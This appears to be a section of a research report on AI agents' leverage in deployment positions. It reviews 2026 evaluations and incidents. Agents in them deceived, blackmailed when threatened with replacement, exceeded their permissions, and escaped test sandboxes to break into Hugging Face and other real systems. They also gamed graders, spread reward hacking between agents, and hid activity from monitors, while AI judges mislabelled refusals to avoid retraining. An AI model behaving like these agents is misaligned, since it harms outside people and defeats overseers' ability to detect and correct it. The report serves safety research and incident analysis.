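UK AISI also tested what models do when sabotage is already under way. Another model began a sabotage attempt, and the tested model took over partway through, with the earlier reasoning and actions in its history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output to users conflicted with its own reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know what causes the difference.

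The 7% continuation rate is mainly informative about handovers, in which one agent inherits another's unfinished work. It doesn't estimate how often Mythos Preview would sabotage real research, because the model never started an attempt itself. A company might count on the second agent in a handover to notice what the first did wrong. The company would also need to know how often the second agent reports sabotage, since an agent that doesn't continue it may still fail to report it.

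This kind of test also depends on the model treating the inserted history as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that results could be invalid if models recognize such insertions and act on that knowledge. In the paper that accompanies AISI's account, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found little sign that the four Claude models recognized the insertions.

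### Agentic misalignment in 2025 and 2026

An earlier study, run by Anthropic in 2025, tested 16 models from a larger group of developers in a different job. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company, where it could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. The company gave the model a harmless business goal. In some versions, the model learned that it would be replaced that day. In others, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal.

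When there was both a threat and a conflict, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The rates for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-235B were 15% or less. With neither a threat nor a conflict, Anthropic saw no such misbehaviour.

Anthropic designed the scenarios so that harmful action seemed to be the only way the models could reach their goals. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what an email agent would do in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case in a real deployment. The scenario does show how permissions combine. The agent found the compromising information because it could read everyone's email, and it could make the threat because nobody had to approve its messages.

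The models in that study are now old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a successor study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), covers newer models from six developers and more kinds of work. The researchers looked for scenarios in which models misbehaved, revised those scenarios, and then ran the final versions 20 times for each model. An AI judge classified the results.

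| Simulated job | Behaviour counted | Highest rate | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent at an AI company | Secretly interfering with the research | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | Kimi K2.6 once; ten models never |
| Assistant on a company founder's laptop | Altering records that could be evidence of fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 runs | Ten models at least once; Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never |
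| Assistant to an AI safety team | Sending confidential information outside the company without permission | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | Six models once each; six never |

Many models interfered with the research openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed it without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time. Open interference still overrides the people in charge, but they can reverse it much sooner because they know about it. Whether a model discloses its interference mainly affects time to discovery, one of the five criteria for comparing positions.

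The table can't show which job is most dangerous, because the laptop assistant was following a dishonest user's requests while the research agent was acting against its instructions. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using the rates to rank models, because they tailored the scenarios to some models more than others. By their statistical method, a model with no incidents in 20 runs could still misbehave in about 16% of runs.

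### Models that judge other models

Lynch and colleagues also ran a more tightly controlled experiment on a job similar to monitoring other agents. An AI judge read 18 transcripts and had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied what they told the judge about how they would use the label.

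When told that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. This fell to 27.8% when the instructions mentioned no such consequence, and to 16.7% when they said that the "compliant" label would be used to discourage behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time with the first set of instructions and 3.3% with the last. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence affected the judgements.

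Stricter definitions reduced Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it then gave no usable label in about three-quarters of attempts. Most of these responses were deliberate refusals. In a separate version, the judges could formally decline to answer. Several Claude models used this option most of the time but still gave a wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts.

Lynch and colleagues report results for four models from other developers, which gave wrong labels in 1.1% to 14.4% of attempts under the first version. These models may not be more reliable judges than Claude models in general, because the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important. Other models might have given more wrong labels on a different set of transcripts.

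Lynch and colleagues point out that if a research agent sabotaged work it objected to, a judge with the same objection might not report the sabotage. They observed the two failures only in separate experiments. A company could reduce this danger by using a judge from another developer and having people recheck some of its labels.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in a real job. In its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test before acting. Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. This doesn't establish that recognizing a test caused the better behaviour, since whatever made a scenario seem real might itself have made misbehaviour more likely.

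A later experiment provides stronger evidence. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The model's good record had therefore depended partly on its awareness of the test.

Researchers can look for this awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test without prompting, or by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones. In AISI's early round, Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, compared with 17.1% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI could not see its reasoning. Even when researchers can read a model's reasoning, the lack of such a mention is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

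This makes AISI's later results harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage, but according to Kirk and colleagues, it also mentioned tests unusually often. Its behavior could reflect better alignment, suspicion that it was being tested, or both. When asked, all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave better. After a security incident in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the events in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even if a model reasons that the situation is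 a simulation.

Positions with high leverage may be especially hard to test. AISI's simulated computer environment was realistic enough that, on ordinary coding tasks, even the best model in the early round identified the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could recognize the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the work seemed unusually sensitive. Better software can't remove that clue, because the job itself involves sensitive work. Souly and colleagues argue that such tests can still be informative if equally sensitive real work would make a model just as suspicious.

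### Auditing models trained to sabotage

The studies described so far measure how willing models are to misbehave. Anthropic has also tested whether its audits would catch a known saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but didn't train them to hide it. They added two benign models and asked an auditor, who didn't know which were which, to identify the saboteurs.

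An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work. The human auditor, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the transcripts. The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic and each of the two benign models a less than 50% chance. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right only one time in 32, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, though five models are a small sample.

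The automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs without the human. It usually spotted the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence didn't stand out in its overall reports and average scores for the other two models. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for suspicious behaviour and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, almost the same as for a model that always scores 2. The human auditor avoided this problem by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

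Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Against a released version of Sonnet 4.5, the automated agent would have succeeded alone. In another respect, the test was too easy, because the saboteurs did not try to avoid detection and some stated their intentions in their reasoning. If a model's only sabotage were slightly poor work, an auditor would have to examine its average performance over many tasks, which Anthropic's automated agents have not yet done well.

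The saboteurs misbehaved much more on Anthropic's own work than elsewhere, so an audit without that work could easily have passed them. Organizations therefore need to test a model on the tasks it will do in its intended position, as well as general ones. This supports Pistillo and colleagues' advice to test government models under the conditions of their intended use.

Auditors do much worse when someone sabotages research covertly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert sabotaged research projects. Human auditors did little better than chance at recognizing the sabotaged projects, and fully identified only 17% of the sabotage. Detection may also become harder as models change. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let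 people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also cause harm by setting an example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments were preregistered, so their design and planned analysis were fixed in advance. They covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

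The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test. An agent cheated if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, and software labelled each program as accepted or rejected.

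| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them where other agents could copy them, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated as well. These rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Agents also copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones in more direct comparisons, where only the label changed.

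Some agents cheated without having seen an example. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted work if it passed the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

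Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent may therefore limit the spread of cheating, provided it doesn't inherit the record of accepted work.

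To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to always cheat and 64 to always work honestly. Among the rest, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

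All the cheating in the large networks happened on one programming problem, and on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. These results show that cheating can spread widely, but not how often it would spread. Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and began with a planted cheat. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

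Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied the same cheat when the record labelled it as accepted. In the networks, cheating after three rounds was at 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Reversing the acceptance afterwards was less effective, as a note that an audit had overturned it reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

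These findings suggest that an agent can influence everyone who learns from its work, including those whose work it has no permission to change. At the 94% rate, an accepted cheat seen by three teammates would lead about three of them to cheat, and one seen by 15 would lead about 14 to cheat. A coding agent that contributes to a widely used project could have much more of this influence than one that works on private files. People and agents that decide which work to accept are especially influential because their approval can encourage others to copy a mistake.

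Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that agents can't see. Removing rejected work from the shared record also seems sensible, but the experiments didn't test this. They also didn't test whether more serious misconduct, such as sabotage of safety research, would spread in the same way.

### What a comparison of positions would have to measure

These experiments measure how readily models misbehave or how well others detect it. None compares how much harm the same model could do from different positions. The summer 2026 study used several jobs, but the temptation and the kind of misbehaviour also changed with the job.

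Ranking positions by how willing agents are to misbehave in them can be misleading. Suppose a support agent misbehaves in 10% of runs and does 20 units of harm each time, while an agent that releases software misbehaves in 1% of runs and does 5,000 units each time. The support agent misbehaves ten times as often, but the release agent has 250 times the leverage because it does that much more harm per incident. The release agent's average harm per run is also higher, at 50 units compared with 2.

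A study of leverage can assume the agent is misaligned, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for a model to misbehave. They could take a model trained to cause harm, as Treutlein and colleagues did, and place it in each job in a simulated organization. Test awareness would be less of a problem because researchers wouldn't need to find out what the model would choose to do. The results would still depend on the model's skill at sabotage, so they would need to repeat the study with models of different abilities.

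An honest agent in the same job would provide a baseline, since honest agents also make mistakes. For each position, the researchers could calculate

*L* = *D*ₛ − *D*ₕ,

where *L* is leverage, *D*ₛ is the average damage with the saboteur and *D*ₕ is the average damage with the honest agent. If the saboteur caused 120 hours of lost service and the honest agent caused 20, misalignment would account for 100 hours. The organization's usual checks would have to operate in both cases, because leverage depends on them. Running the same job with and without each check would show how much that check helped.

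The simulation would also need to include other organizations that depended on the first one, or it would miss the cascading failures that make some suppliers important. It would have to continue after the agent's last action, until people discovered the damage and repaired what they could. A study that stopped when the agent finished its task would record almost no harm from a missed intrusion or a small research error. Human reviewers would need a realistic workload and should not know which agents were saboteurs or how many there were.

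Harm is the hardest thing to measure because lost service, leaked secrets and corrupted research have no obvious common unit. Researchers could report hours of lost service, repair costs, people affected and secrets exposed separately, then test whether the ranking of positions changed under different weights. If one position ranked highest under every reasonable weighting, the lack of a common unit would matter little.

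Detecting rare disasters would require many runs. If a position led to a severe outcome in one run out of 100, a study with 100 runs would have about a 37% chance of missing it. The simulated permissions, checks and dependencies would also have to match those of real organizations, which publish little about how many of their agents can act without approval.

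## What reported incidents show

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted against real people's computers, websites or software. Most began in capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests where the agent has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with hacking, to measure everything the model can do.

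### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a difficult set of these exercises when its models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had a limited internet connection. They exploited this service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They also broke into a customer's application on another cloud platform, Modal, and gained full administrator access to one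 of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Many agents already had the flag but wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

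An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down the package service. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the people leading this response did not know about the agents' messages. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

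OpenAI had therefore found and fixed a symptom two weeks before it understood the cause. A comparison of deployment positions should measure time to discovery up to the point when people know enough to stop the harm, which can be much later than the first sign of trouble.

Agents can also inherit access from earlier agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. A list of that model's permissions would not have included this access. Employers in CERT's insider cases had similarly lost track of old passwords.

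### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Staff began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They found a fourth in August. All four began in capture-the-flag exercises that the evaluation company Irregular had built. According to their instructions, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the first three incidents, the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

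- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognized in every run that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
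- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

The first search had missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found it while preparing transcripts for METR, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

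The search found all four again, which is some evidence that it worked. But the reviewer was also a Claude model, and Anthropic has found that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor. In a later test, monitors that read agents' reasoning after the fact caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

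Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

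### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The agents worked on machines isolated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

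AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the tests while they ran.

The 21% figure applies to one hard challenge under unusual conditions. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed for the intended solution. Järviniemi and colleagues later found similar problems in other developers' models, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

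Mythos 5 could propose code to the open-source project, as anyone could, but it needed a maintainer's approval to merge it. An agent that could merge changes without approval would not have needed to deceive anyone.

### Forms on real websites

Some incidents happened outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, or worked around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents.

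In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, falsely saying that it might have information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

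Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Bot Mutiny reports that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though by the dates in Fortune's account, 81 days passed between the tip and Anthropic's call. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

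### Deletions in ordinary work

Agents have also caused damage while doing ordinary jobs. In Stix and colleagues' example from 2025, a coding agent deleted a production database against its instructions, using access it already had. The subagents that deleted computing jobs at Anthropic likewise had the access they needed.

In both cases, the agents could do much more than their users wanted. The instruction to change nothing could protect the database only if the agent followed it, whereas read-only access would have protected it either way. The agent in Philadelphia had a list of forbidden actions but was still technically able to submit a form. An organization that judges an agent's leverage by its instructions will therefore underestimate that leverage.

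Deletions are easy to spot, so these two cases are weak evidence about how often agents in ordinary jobs make small, unwanted changes that leave everything running.

### How long discovery took

The delays ranged from three days to more than six months.

| Incident | When the activity began | When the organization running the agent discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months |
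| Earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet | 26 May | 19 July, though one team saw part of it in late May | 54 days |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

The longest delays occurred even though records existed. Anthropic had transcripts of its four incidents, but nobody recognized the problem in them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. AISI was faster because its security software raised an alert about network traffic and staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes.

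The affected organizations were often no quicker to notice. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three companies in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, however, reported the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A deployer therefore cannot count on outsiders to complain when its agent harms them.

Even AISI's response might be too slow for some kinds of harm. The package that Mythos 5 published was up for only about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, but 15 systems had already run it. For an agent that can distribute software, a check before release is much more useful than a fast response afterward. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.

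### Does configuration matter more than the job?

A ranking based on job titles would probably have put the agents in the cybersecurity tests near the bottom, because they were solving exercises whose results were supposed to matter only to the evaluators. They reached real companies because of network connections, missing safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, weaknesses in a shared service.

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The agents could have had the same job, model and instructions and harmed nobody, which is a serious objection to ranking positions by job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that internet access was accidental in its own tests but deliberate in AISI's. In both cases, it let the agents reach outsiders. In its later account of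 the incident, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

The objection is right about job titles, but it is less damaging to a ranking of deployment positions, because a position includes the systems an agent can reach. Doing an exercise on a sealed machine is a different position from doing it on a machine with internet access. "Solves test exercises" also describes the job incompletely. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which included unreleased models, were operating without the usual filters and had been assigned to break into computers. A full description of the position would have given good reason to worry about the network connection.

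Jobs also differ in how much access they require. An agent can solve a capture-the-flag exercise on an isolated machine, so correcting the configuration removes nearly all of its access without stopping the work. An agent that operates a cloud service must be able to affect that service, so its deployer can restrict particular actions or add approvals but can't remove the access altogether without ending the job. Poor configuration can give any agent far more access than its job requires.

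In OpenAI's incident, the agents got out even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them. For models this capable, an agent's documented configuration may predict what it can reach no better than its job title does. But the agents had to exploit several weaknesses to get that far, and they caused an outage and set off an alert along the way. An agent assigned to administer the research cluster would have had much of that access from the start, and its use of administrator credentials would have looked normal.

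### Why the harm was small

The reported harm was small compared with that of the CrowdStrike outage or the worst human insider cases. One explanation is that the agents did not hold powerful positions. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 could not approve its own code. The false tip in Philadelphia had no more authority than any other message sent through a public form. An agent that sorted tips for the police could have affected investigations much more directly.

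That explanation fits OpenAI's incident less well. By the end, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and to a research cluster at OpenAI, so they no longer lacked power. They did limited damage largely because they were trying to get answers to test questions. Agents with the same access that were trying to destroy data or stay hidden could have done much more, so the harm done is a poor measure of the agents' leverage.

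Narrow goals also limited the harm in Anthropic's four incidents. The company found that its models kept trying to solve the exercises, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to conceal evidence. AISI's case was more worrying in this respect because the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code.

Most of these agents had both limited positions and narrow goals, so the incidents cannot show how much each factor reduced the harm. They are some evidence that an agent can be dangerous without hostile goals. The agents at OpenAI and AISI took serious actions to get a test result, and agents in powerful positions will also have tasks they find difficult or impossible.

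### Incidents that nobody has reported

These accounts cover only what the organizations found and chose to disclose, and the early ones were incomplete. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident affected more outside organizations than the company first reported. Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four. Another independent tester disclosed cases on the day AISI published its report, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

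The timing of the reports partly reflects when people started looking for incidents. Anthropic's incidents had begun by January but became public only after OpenAI's disclosure led to a search. So the cluster of reports in July and August is only weak evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous that summer, even though the incidents contributed to Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating.

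The searches were also more likely to find incidents in some positions than in others. AI companies keep detailed transcripts of tests and can scan millions of them. A hospital or ministry that uses an agent may keep fewer records, or have nobody who knows what to look for. Most known incidents come from testing, but this does not show that testing is the most dangerous use of agents.

Reports for recent months are probably the least complete. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident, even though it had the transcripts. If other organizations take as long, they will not find some incidents from late 2026 until mid-2027.
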